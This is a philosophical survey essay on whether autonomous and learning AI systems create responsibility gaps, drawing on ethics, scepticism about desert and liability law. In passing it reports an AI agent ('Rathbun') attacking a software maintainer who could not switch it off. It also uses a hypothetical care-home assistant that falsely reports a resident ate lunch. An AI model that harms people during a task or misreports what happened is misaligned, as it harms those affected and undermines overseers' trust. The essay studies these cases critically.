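Without the fifth step there would be no gap. Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps* that a storm can destroy a house without leaving a responsibility gap, even if the owner wishes there were someone to blame. Sparrow supports the fifth step by arguing that we treat our enemies "like vermin" if nobody can answer for their deaths. He concludes that it would be wrong to use weapons that leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines, so morality and law will have to adapt.

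### Does responsibility require control?

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too young to blame but independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, think the comparison instead supports the conclusion that someone is responsible. If an officer gives a child a gun and the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible, even though he couldn't control what the child did.

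They also describe a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car when it hit him, but she is still responsible because she knew the risk and decided to drive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks likewise complain that philosophers have paid too little attention to indirect responsibility.

This is a good objection to the first step. An officer who launches an aircraft can know that it may bomb the wrong people without knowing whom it will bomb. Matthias comes close to seeing this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", although it seems to be the main one.

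The epilepsy example doesn't settle how much blame users deserve, though. Lauwaert and Oimann think that when a self-driving car hits a cyclist, the most obvious culprit is the person who chose to use it, since she knew such accidents happen. But bus passengers also know that buses sometimes hit people. The driver with epilepsy took a risk she had good reason to avoid, whereas someone who takes a driverless taxi may have picked the safest way home. Lauwaert and Oimann also accept that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred.

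### Five parts of responsibility

The philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs argued in 2022 that the word "responsibility" causes much of the trouble. Its original model is a conversation in which one person answers to another, as a defendant answers to a judge. People now use it for several different moral relations, and Heinrichs compares it to a Swiss army knife, which is handy but no substitute for a full set of tools. He distinguishes five parts, besides the purely causal sense in which rain is responsible for a wet road:

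- *Accountability* is being able to justify what one did and being expected to.
- *Blameworthiness* is being a fitting target of blame. Heinrichs thinks it requires the ability to change one's conduct for moral reasons, which is more than learning from rewards and punishments.
- *Liability* is a duty to compensate or make good a harm.
- *Obligation* is a duty to do something, such as keeping a workplace safe.
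- *Virtue* is what people have in mind when they call someone a responsible person.

Suppose a man is carrying a mirrored wardrobe door across a street. A driverless taxi mistakes the reflection for open road, hits him and breaks his leg. The company had tested its cars thoroughly and met every safety standard, and nobody in the industry had thought of mirrors.

| | What it would involve here | Does anyone fill it? |
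|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Justifying the decision to run the taxi after those tests | Yes, the company and its engineers |
| Blameworthiness | Having done wrong without an excuse | No |
| Liability | Paying for the injury | Yes, if the law or a contract makes someone pay without fault |
| Obligation | Finding the cause and correcting it in every car | Yes, the company |
| Virtue | Taking these duties seriously | That depends on the people at the company |

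Blame is the only kind of responsibility that clearly falls on nobody here. Someone would be to blame if an engineer had reported the problem with mirrors six months earlier and her manager had ignored her. The taxi would be just as autonomous in that case, so its autonomy isn't what excuses the company.

Investigators may also find fault that nobody noticed at first. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Whatever one thinks about the taxi's mistake, people at Cruise were responsible for leaving the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. In 2024, the company admitted that the report was false.

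### Causes and reasons

Engineers often try to make machines accountable by making them explainable, for example by recording which inputs led to which output. Heinrichs objects that explaining what caused an action is different from giving a reason for it. If a police officer asks a driver why she went through a red light, she could answer that her passenger was bleeding to death, because that could justify what she did. Saying that certain neurons fired and her foot stayed on the pedal would not answer the question, even if it were true.

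The taxi's records might show that it classified the mirror as road with 97% confidence. Heinrichs would say that this describes a cause, so it doesn't make the taxi accountable. Someone could use the records to ask the company why it trained the taxi without examples of mirrors. Explainability may therefore help people hold each other to account, which is a good reason to want it.

Heinrichs wrote about fairly narrow tools. Language models can also produce justifications. For example, one installed in a taxi might generate the explanation that the taxi was trying not to delay the ambulance behind it. If true, that would at least be the right kind of answer.

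### Half an agent

Heinrichs lists many questions about Sparrow's aircraft, such as whether the officer had a duty to prevent war crimes by her equipment and whether the manufacturer should have warned her. He has "little doubt" that each has an answer once we know the details. In his view, there seems to be a responsibility gap only when people treat a machine as half an agent, able to act but not to answer for its acts. He holds that only people can be responsible for what a tool does, and that a machine could answer for itself if it ever became a real agent.

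This helps to explain why Sparrow's example is so disturbing. Sparrow says the aircraft decided to kill prisoners because guarding them was expensive, and a human who did that would be a murderer. According to Da Silva, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich uses the same comparison to define a responsibility gap. In his definition, a gap exists when something that is only minimally an agent does something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human would have been responsible had they done it. People who see the taxi as a machine with a fault will probably feel less of a gap than people who think it chose to drive at the man.

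But Heinrichs hasn't ruled out partial agents. He sets aside machines that can apply what they have learned as broadly as humans can, because he thinks their actions would probably be their own. An agent like Rathbun is far more versatile than the tools he had in mind, but it still isn't clear that blaming it makes sense. A child soldier also has purposes without being fully answerable for them, so some agents do fall into the middle ground that Sparrow describes.

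If the army asks who is to blame for the bombing and the answer is "nobody", Heinrichs's analysis has no gap, because the question has an answer. But people may find that answer hard to accept, and it is exactly the result Sparrow was worried about. Dividing responsibility into parts doesn't remove the worry, though it shows more precisely what is missing.

### Other ways to divide it

Daniel Tigard, who denied in a 2021 paper that technology creates any responsibility gap, divides responsibility into three parts, following the philosopher David Shoemaker. An act is *attributable* to someone if it shows what she is like, so that others can judge her by it. She is *answerable* for it if others can ask for her reasons. She is *accountable* if they can blame or punish her. The labels are confusing because Heinrichs counts what Tigard calls answerability as accountability.

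Tigard thinks people can even hold an AI system accountable, by imposing sanctions on it and correcting its bad habits so that it does better in future. This resembles Floridi and Sanders's proposal to "censure" machines. Such correction is sensible maintenance, but it doesn't hold the system morally accountable, any more than training a dog to stay off the sofa holds the dog morally accountable. It counts as conditioning under Heinrichs's distinction between conditioning and moral reasons.

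Da Silva adds that if there are several kinds of responsibility, there can also be several kinds of gap. If the taxi company explains everything to the injured man but refuses to pay, he is still out of pocket. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) identify four gaps, which concern whether anyone is culpable, whether people can understand and explain what they do with a machine, whether the public can get reasons from those in charge, and whether engineers and users know their duties. These gaps can also arise with machines that don't learn.

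In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) compares philosophers' definitions of a responsibility gap and concludes that the concept is defective. He would replace it with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* is a faulty distribution of control over what a machine does.

Both concepts fit the Matplotlib case better than the original one does. Rathbun's anonymous operator may well have been to blame all along, so there was an epistemic responsibility gap, and requiring AI agents to be registered to a named person would help to close it. Control was also misaligned, since Shambaugh could see the attack but couldn't switch Rathbun off, while the operator could but wasn't watching closely. Neither description requires deciding whether Rathbun was an agent.

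The second concept also directs attention to the time before an accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the usual examples really show a lack of control, which is dangerous whether or not anybody deserves blame afterwards. If a taxi's passenger can see a child in the road but cannot stop the car, fitting a stop button is more urgent than working out who would be at fault. The replacement concepts leave out Matthias's original case, in which everybody knows who did what and nobody did wrong. That case is a sad accident, and perhaps it needs no special name.

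### Too many people

On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. The crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the ship had no light to warn the captain that they were open. Philosophers call this a *problem of many hands* because so many people contributed that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish it from a responsibility gap because several people were responsible in the ferry case, and the difficulty was working out each person's share.

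*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that AI's responsibility gap is not a separate problem. It is either the problem of many hands, if we look for responsible individuals, or the question of whether a group, such as a company, can be responsible, if we don't. This probably describes most real accidents with AI, since a driverless taxi depends on thousands of people, any of whom may have been a little careless. It fits the accident with the mirror less well. The ferry's crew and designers each did something wrong, so one can try to add up their faults. If a thousand engineers each did nothing wrong, there are no faults to add up, unless the company can be at fault when none of its members is.

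Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that even faultless people are responsible in one sense, so AI leaves too much responsibility rather than too little. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but if the parents asked him what happened and he replied that it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would be treating them appallingly. Kiener concludes that the driver is *strictly answerable*. On his account, people are strictly answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

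Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach but can't do it today, he still has that reason, so he should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver was obliged to guard against running people over, and his precautions failed. He can no longer prevent the death, so he should do the next best thing, which includes explaining himself to the parents and acknowledging his part.

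With AI, many people may be in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and neither person was at fault, but both are answerable. The testers, the regulators and the people who designed the display may be answerable too. Kiener says that sharing responsibility doesn't reduce it, because Dan can't excuse himself by pointing to Carol's role.

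Nobody can in practice demand an answer from everyone involved, and picking out a few of them would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone can solve this dilemma by voluntarily taking responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable. A taxi company could do this in advance by promising to answer for whatever its cars do.

Kiener's account of the lorry driver is convincing, but it may describe decency rather than responsibility. A passenger who refused to talk to the parents would also be callous, though she hadn't caused anything. Kiener replies that it hardly matters whether strict answerability is "genuine" responsibility. Once people have a fair way to demand answers, he sees no need to blame anyone unless the answers reveal a fault. That seems right for the taxi but is less satisfying for Sparrow's aircraft, where the dead soldiers' families would hear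 many people say they had been careful and done their best. But they could hardly all have been careful if they sent out an armed machine that might kill prisoners to save money, so some of the answers would probably reveal a fault.

### Would it matter if nobody were to blame?

Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in a 2025 paper that the AI responsibility gap is, in the words of its title, "not new, inevitable, unproblematic". Demirtas imagines a soldier who takes all reasonable precautions, shoots an arrow into a war zone and kills someone she didn't mean to kill. She isn't responsible for the death, yet nobody thinks arrows raise a new philosophical problem.

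Peter Königs also accepts that gaps can arise but thinks we needn't worry much about them. The usual worry is that people will be careless if nobody will blame them. Königs answers that a gap can arise only when nobody has been careless or malicious. A manufacturer that skips its tests is to blame for the result, however autonomous its product is, so manufacturers still have a reason to test.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that Königs contradicts himself. A calamity is by definition bad, so nobody can consistently say that one happened but troubled no one. Champagne thinks a responsibility gap is also bad by definition, and that if Matthias had called it "the responsibility problem", nobody would have been tempted to say that it existed but wasn't a problem.

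This is right about the word "gap" but doesn't settle much. If a gap is by definition the lack of something we need, then Königs should say that the absence of a culprit after a blameless accident isn't a gap. His claim about accidents would be the same, and Champagne would still have to show that we need a culprit.

Champagne also objects to the arrow, because an arrow doesn't choose where to go. He suggests a better comparison with the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cowboys with minds of their own. He asks whether we would give such guns to the police. Presumably we wouldn't, but then a police chief who bought them would be to blame if a bullet went after a bystander. Champagne insists that once a robot is truly autonomous, even "a company run by saints" has no say in what it does. But the company could still have kept the robot in the laboratory, as he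 goes on to recommend. If releasing it was reckless, Königs is right that someone is to blame, but if releasing it was reasonable, the accident looks more like the one with the arrow.

John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) and argues that some gaps are welcome. Some choices do harm whatever one decides, and making them can haunt people. As Da Silva explains the proposal, it may be better to hand such a choice to a machine, which feels no anguish, and accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome. This could spare a doctor with one ventilator and two patients the distress of choosing between them. But like the harbour authority with its rescue robot, the hospital would still have made the choice, though it may be easier to bear when made before anyone knows who the patients will be.

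### Who pays

Courts have to decide who is responsible for harm even while philosophers disagree. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline didn't allow claims after travel, as another page of the website explained, and it refused to refund him.

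Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

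Rivers didn't have to decide whether the chatbot acted, understood the question or had reasons. If a human employee had given the same wrong answer at a ticket desk, the airline would normally have been liable too, so the chatbot's status made no difference to who should pay. But the case doesn't show how to deal with a blameless accident, because Rivers found Air Canada negligent. It is also a small-claims decision that other courts needn't follow.

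For blameless accidents, the law needs *strict liability*, which makes someone pay even if they were not at fault. Road traffic law often provides it. In Germany, the keeper of a car must have insurance and is normally liable for injuries the car causes, even if nobody drove badly. The man with the mirror would probably be compensated there without any discussion of autonomy.

The European Union has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since the 1980s. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software and AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but a court can presume these things if the technology is so complex that proving them is too difficult.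 Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The manufacturer of a learning machine therefore can't escape liability just by pointing out, as Matthias's lift company would, that the machine changed after it left the factory.

But one of the defences reintroduces the knowledge condition. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, though member states may restrict this defence. A taxi manufacturer might try to use it in the case of the mirror, but this would be difficult because makers of self-driving cars already know about mirrors. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help Moffatt or the executive on the 34th floor.

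Those people have to rely on contracts or on national negligence laws. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to harm them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the plan, and AIhub reports that the proposal has been "withdrawn entirely" as part of a wider retreat from regulation. So someone who loses money because of an AI system may have a good claim in one member state and a hopeless one in another.

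Da Silva doubts that legal liability can fill a gap in moral responsibility, because someone who has to pay for a harm may not be morally responsible for it. An insurer that pays for a broken leg, for example, isn't morally responsible for the injury. The payment covers the man's medical bills, but if he also wants to know why nobody tested the taxi with mirrors, the company owes him an answer, even if it did nothing wrong.

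## What if nobody, human or machine, deserves blame?

People who argue about responsibility gaps assume that humans normally deserve blame for the wrongs they do and that machines are the exception. Sceptics about moral responsibility think humans don't deserve blame either. If the sceptics are right, nobody deserves blame when a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian or when a drunk driver does.

The sceptics deny one kind of responsibility, which the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls basic desert. Someone who deserves blame in this sense deserves it just because she knowingly did wrong, regardless of any good the blame might do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the idea with an all-knowing judge who hands out rewards and punishments after death. Punishment can't deter or reform anyone by then, so the only reason for a murderer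 to fare worse than a nurse would be what each of them deserves. Sceptics say there is no such reason, though they agree that murder is wrong and that the police should stop murderers.

### Galen Strawson's regress

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994) imagines a man going to buy a cake with his last ten-pound note. A collector is shaking an Oxfam tin outside the shop, and the man feels that what he does next is entirely up to him.

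Suppose he buys the cake. Strawson would say he did it because of the way he is mentally. To be truly responsible for buying it, he would have to be truly responsible for being that way, so he would have to have chosen it, consciously and for reasons. But he could only have made that choice based on preferences and principles he already had. To be responsible for those, he would have to have chosen them too, based on still earlier ones, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

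The man can still decide to become more generous, and he may succeed. But Strawson argues that his wish to change and his success would also come from his heredity and experience. And if a random event in his brain had made him give the money away, he would be no more responsible for that than for his genes. So the argument doesn't depend on determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens.

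Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make it intelligible to punish people justly in hell. Some critics think this sets the standard too high, since someone might deserve a reproach without deserving eternal torment. Strawson could answer that his regress argument applies whatever the size of the penalty. But the critics have a point, because it is much less obvious that people must have created themselves to deserve a reproach than to deserve hell.

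Other critics, such as Alfred Mele and Randolph Clarke, deny that people must be responsible for how they are to be responsible for what they do. A builder, for example, can be responsible for a house without having made the bricks. Strawson's defenders doubt that an act could be up to someone if nothing that contributed to it was up to them. The builder contributes her skill, but the regress applies to that too.

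Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that common sense both supports and contradicts the intuition that people must have made themselves who they are to deserve blame. People soften towards a thief when they hear about his childhood, but they also condemn a cruel boss without asking where the cruelty came from. This reply seems right, so the sceptic needs more than that intuition.

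### Professor Plum

Pereboom starts with a case in which most people would withhold blame, then changes it a little at a time. In every version, Professor Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. Plum reasons the same way each time, is generally able to respond to moral reasons, and isn't driven by an irresistible desire. The versions differ only in where his selfish reasoning comes from.

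| Version | Why Plum reasons so selfishly |
|---|---|
| Button | Neuroscientists alter his brain just before he starts to think about White |
| Programming | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life so that he would one day decide this way |
| Training | His community brought him up to be selfish before he was able to resist |
| Ordinary life | He had a normal upbringing, in a universe where determinism is true |

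Plum doesn't seem responsible when the scientists press the button. According to the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom argues that no difference between one version and the next could make him responsible. For example, it shouldn't matter whether the scientists intervened a few seconds before the murder or forty years before. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary version either, and neither is any other murderer in a universe like Plum's.

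Pereboom thinks people are no more deserving of blame if determinism is false. Suppose Plum's moral and selfish motives were evenly balanced and chance tipped them towards murder. Then nothing about Plum would have settled what he did.

De Marco and Cyr (2024) survey the replies in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. *Soft-line* replies hold that Plum differs in some relevant way from an ordinary murderer. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that someone under direct manipulation isn't exercising intentional agency at all. This would explain why we excuse Plum when the scientists press the button, but not why we excuse him in the programming version, where nobody is interfering with him by the time he decides. Gudmunsen's proposal, that an agent isn't autonomous if someone else is the causal source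 of what it does, is also a soft-line reply. It has trouble when an accident has the same effect as the scientists' manipulation, as in the case of Beth and the electrical field. If a freak storm changed a gentle woman's values overnight and she murdered her neighbour, blaming her would seem as harsh as blaming Plum.

Philosophers who give *hard-line* replies accept that Plum is responsible even when he is manipulated. Michael McKenna suggests starting from the ordinary case instead. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to think that an ordinary murderer in a deterministic universe is blameless. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should be equally undecided about the case of Plum and the button. Pereboom answers that an open-minded person should let the strange cases influence her view of the ordinary one. That is fair, but the ordinary case may also influence our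 view of the strange ones, and many people are at least as sure that murderers deserve blame as they are that Plum doesn't.

### What happens to the contrast with machines

People often say that a machine can't deserve blame because its makers determined what it is like, but Plum's case shows how hard it is to apply this reasoning only to machines. A sceptic excuses both the machine and the murderer. A hard-liner such as Harry Frankfurt excuses neither for this reason, so a machine with all of Plum's abilities could deserve as much blame as he does. Only a soft-line reply lets someone excuse the machine because of its origins and still blame the murderer.

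The contrast may have another basis, since existing machines may lack Plum's abilities. But future machines could have them.

Sceptics can also treat people and machines differently without claiming that anyone deserves blame or suffering. According to the Stanford entry, scepticism leaves room for other kinds of responsibility, such as being open to demands to give reasons for one's actions. Rathbun's operator could explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack, could have switched it off earlier, and could supervise the next one properly.

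Sparrow objects to weapons that leave nobody responsible. If he means that somebody must deserve blame, and the sceptics are right that nobody does, his argument counts against rifles as much as against robots.

### What is blame for?

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, asks what blame and praise do for people and whether that gives us reason to fear a responsibility gap. She distrusts blame, as the sceptics do, but doesn't rely on their arguments. She assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame and that gaps therefore arise, but denies that AI created the problem.

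She first collects the functions that philosophers have attributed to blame and praise. Each could be tested on a machine that learns from feedback. Suppose an AI assistant in a care home tells a woman that her father has eaten his lunch when he hasn't. The staff mark the answer as bad, and the developers use such marks to adjust the model.

Daniel Dennett defends punishment as a way to regulate conduct. Most people are rational enough for threats to deter them from breaking the rules, and those who follow the rules share in the benefits of cooperation. The marks can regulate the assistant's conduct without threats, because training on them makes false reports less likely whether or not the assistant cares about its marks.

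Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer think blame should also *cultivate agency*. A boy whose friends resent his lies may come to see what is wrong with lying and so become more sensitive to moral reasons. The assistant might learn that families need the truth, or it might only learn to avoid false reports that the staff can check. Gogoshin points out that blame can teach people the wrong lesson too. Drivers may keep to the speed limit because they fear a fine, without thinking about whom they might hit. Testing humans and machines in unfamiliar cases can help show whether feedback has taught them the right lesson.

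A third function is *moral address*. Miranda Fricker thinks blame is meant to inspire remorse, which she describes as "a pained moral perception of the wrong one has done". The assistant could acknowledge its mistake and correct the record, but if it feels nothing, it can't feel that pain, so moral address would only partly work on it.

Angela Smith argues that blame is a protest. A victim challenges the idea that it is all right to treat her this way, and wants the wrongdoer or other people to acknowledge the wrong. Protest against a machine can therefore succeed even if the machine learns nothing. Shambaugh's posts about Rathbun gave the public his side of the story, whatever effect they had on the agent.

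Blame also *shapes norms*, since people discover what they expect of each other partly by arguing about who was in the wrong. The home's staff might argue about the lunch and agree that the assistant should never report anything it hasn't confirmed. They could do this without the assistant taking part, then train it to follow the rule. Training would spread a bad rule too, and Gogoshin makes the same complaint about blame, that it enforces unjust norms as readily as just ones.

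The last function is *retribution*, or making wrongdoers suffer for what they did. A bad mark does this only if it hurts the wrongdoer, and the woman would hardly feel avenged on hearing that the developers had adjusted some numbers. Of the six functions, only retribution fails completely when a machine feels nothing, and Gogoshin thinks people should resist the urge for it anyway.

### Toyota without blame

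Gogoshin also argues that blame does a lot of harm. Hanna Pickard's work on addiction suggests that people find it harder to change when others blame them. Bruce Waller, a sceptic, says that blaming people for things they can't control often makes them helpless and apathetic. A poor man just out of prison may be unable to repay what he stole, and then be blamed even more for not making amends.

This shows that blame often goes wrong, but not that people would behave as well without it. Gogoshin's best evidence on that question is Waller's account of Toyota. In its early days, Waller says, the company fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so they hid small problems, which grew into big ones. Later it treated anyone who reported a problem as a valuable contributor, and its cars became known for having few defects. Air traffic control made a similar change, and errors then fell sharply.

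These examples don't isolate the effect of dropping blame. Toyota also started looking for the deeper causes of problems and taking its workers' ideas seriously, and either change alone might have improved the cars. It is also unclear whether the lesson extends to companies. A worker who hides a loose bolt is afraid of losing his job, and will probably speak up once his job is safe. But a company that hides its product's failure rate may be doing it for the money, and promising not to blame it won't remove that motive.

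Gogoshin concludes that AI doesn't threaten what is valuable in the practice of blame. People can seek reliability by testing machines and restricting where they are used, much as they set boundaries for small children and animals. Human wrongdoers often try to make amends with hollow apologies, whereas AI systems can be "readily reformed". "Readily" seems optimistic, given how hard Matthias says it is to find errors in neural networks.

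Waller proposes focusing on *front-end control*. Everyone with a legitimate stake in an AI system would have to endorse it before it was deployed, knowing what it does, how often it fails and how badly. Their consent should reflect how necessary the system is and how far it serves the public interest. They would then share what she calls *take-charge responsibility*, which resembles a captain's responsibility for a ship. In the care home, the residents, families and staff would accept a known rate of errors in advance, and when the assistant got a lunch wrong, they would try to find out why instead of looking for someone to blame.

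This could work well in a care home, but it is harder to apply to an agent like Rathbun. Shambaugh had a stake in how the agent behaved and never consented to it, and the operator needed nobody's permission to run it. Gogoshin leaves open exactly who counts as a stakeholder, and someone would have to stop people who deploy a system without consent. She excludes even blame meant only to improve future behaviour, so stopping them would need a justification other than blame.

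The sceptic Gregg Caruso compares the treatment of dangerous offenders to quarantine. Health officials may confine a man with an infectious disease to protect others without suggesting that he deserves it. In the same way, a regulator could take away a company's licence because its machines were dangerous. Front-end control probably needs a power like this to be more than a recommendation.

### Does holding people responsible come first?

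Galen Strawson's father, P. F. Strawson, took nearly the opposite view. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he describes a dispute between pessimists, who think blame and punishment would be unjustified if determinism were true, and optimists, who think these practices would still serve a purpose. He turns to what he calls reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, which are reactions to the good or ill will people show each other.

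If a man crashes into a woman on the stairs because somebody pushed him, she has no reason to resent him, since he showed no ill will. She doesn't resent a toddler who bites her either, because toddlers can't yet take part in relationships in which people demand good will from each other. But determinism doesn't imply that everyone is always being pushed, or that everyone is a toddler, so it gives her no reason to stop resenting people in general. Strawson also doubted that arguments could make anyone stop. In *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, McKenna and Russell quote his later remark that our disposition to attitudes like resentment is "naturally secured against arguments" of this kind.

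The son agrees about the psychology, and says that even someone who accepted the regress would feel absolutely free in front of the Oxfam tin. But a feeling can persist without being accurate, just as two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them. The father's point about excuses is stronger, because people don't usually treat the distant causes of an act as an excuse for it. Still, Plum's manipulation does look like an excuse, even though nobody pushed him and he isn't a child.

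Many philosophers have drawn from P. F. Strawson the more radical idea that our practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible. This reverses the traditional view that we should hold someone responsible only if she already is. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, use this difference to sort the debate about AI, while noting that Strawson never stated the reversal himself.

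Oimann and Tollon put Sparrow on the traditional side, along with Heather Roff, who also writes about autonomous weapons. Both find a responsibility gap because nobody has the right kind of control or autonomy. Himmelreich is on the same side but finds no gap, since a commander who can't control the harm a weapon does can still control the risk of it. Tigard and Coeckelbergh start from people's practices, which they regard as flexible enough to cope with AI. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes in a gap. They think the debate has stalled because philosophers who disagree about what responsibility is will also disagree about what would count as a gap in it.

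An obvious problem for the reversed view is that people do blame machines, as Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI that hacked bank accounts. If practice determines who is responsible, perhaps that AI was responsible. Defenders of the view usually answer that the reaction must also be *fitting*. A swimmer who mistakes a floating branch for a snake has reason to be afraid, but her fear isn't fitting, because there is no snake. Blaming a robot might be a similar mistake. But then something about the robot makes the blame unfitting, and if that is its lack of some ability, the view is now much closer to the traditional one. Oimann and Tollon suggest a compromise based on McKenna's work, in which being responsible and holding someone responsible depend on each other.

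Some followers of P. F. Strawson would admit machines to the moral community on two conditions. People must be disposed to resent the machine or feel grateful to it, and the machine must really have the capacities that members ordinarily have, including emotions. A machine that perfectly mimicked a person but had no feelings would meet only the first condition, so resenting it would be as misplaced as resenting a coffee table for bruising one's knee.

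Mimics might qualify as responsible if there were enough of them, since their capacities would then be the ordinary ones. The reply is that a society made up mostly of small children still wouldn't hold the children responsible. That seems true, but it suggests that the capacities matter in themselves and not because they are common.

Someone would also have to find out which machines have emotions. One suggestion is to borrow a rule from research on octopuses and credit a machine with a human capacity only when nothing else explains its behaviour. This test would be very hard for language models to pass, because they learned from human writing, so imitation could explain almost any emotion they express.

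### What are victims owed?

Those who want to keep the idea that people can deserve blame can say that preventing harm isn't all that matters. Suppose an engineer hides a fault in a driverless taxi, and a child dies. By the time anyone finds out, he has retired and will never design anything again. If the only question were how to prevent more deaths, there might be no reason to do anything about him, yet the child's parents would rightly think he owed them something.

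Pereboom can agree with much of this. His account keeps a kind of blame that aims to protect potential victims, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character. People could ask the engineer why he did it and whether he thinks it was right, and respond with sorrow or disappointment instead of resentment. The parents could get the truth, an apology and compensation. Pereboom can't endorse the belief that the engineer should suffer simply because of what he did. The parents may want that very much, but this doesn't show that they are owed it.

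The idea of desert also protects people, which may be a better reason to keep it. If punishment is justified only by its future effects, it might seem right to punish an innocent engineer whom everyone believes guilty, or to ruin a careless one to warn others. Both are wrong if people should be punished only as much as they deserve. Caruso's comparison with quarantine offers some of the same protection, since it is wrong to quarantine a healthy man or to hold a sick one after he has recovered. But by that standard the retired engineer, who is no longer a danger, should go free at once.

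Even if nobody deserves to suffer, people may go on demanding punishment. John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that humans are innate retributivists, so as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone who deserves punishment and often find nobody. Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*. The public relies on the law to manage its desire for retribution, and he fears that people will lose trust in the law if it fails to do this.

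Someone could describe this as a gap within our practices, which lead us to look for a culprit but also to excuse everyone we could blame. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who held that position. They instead class Danaher with Himmelreich, as someone who starts from people's capacities and doesn't believe in a responsibility gap. This fits awkwardly with Danaher's later claim that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

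Steven Kraaijeveld replied to Danaher that our retributive intuitions are a poor guide to whom we should blame. That may be true, but as Gogoshin notes, it isn't clear that it answers Danaher's worry. People will still want someone punished even if their intuitions are unreliable. She prefers Königs's answer that sanctions with purely forward-looking aims can also satisfy the public's desire for justice. This is plausible if the engineer's company ignored warnings, since a large fine would deter others and would probably please the parents too. It is less plausible when everyone took proper care, because there is then much less for a fine to deter.

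Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a high-ranking officer could agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the army's robots do, even things she didn't cause. The public would then have someone to blame. Anyone who believes people can deserve punishment should find this uncomfortable, since the officer may have done nothing wrong. A sceptic, who thinks nobody deserves punishment, can't object on that ground and has to justify every penalty by what it achieves. Penalising the officer might achieve something, because an officer who will lose her post if a robot kills prisoners has a strong reason to be careful about which robots she sends out.

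## Do today's language models act for moral reasons?

Semler thinks a machine could act for moral reasons without feeling anything, and Véliz thinks it couldn't. Neither view settles whether any existing machine does. Language models are the obvious candidates, since they discuss moral problems fluently and can act on their conclusions when they run as agents. Some philosophers look for the answer in how the models work, and others in what the models do.

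### Sampling and choosing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a woman asks whether to report a colleague's mistake, and the model puts 70% on "yes" and 30% on "no". If a hundred people sent the same question, about thirty would be told not to report it.

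Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a system that works like this can't be morally responsible. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments is morally responsible.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take one's actions as one's own.
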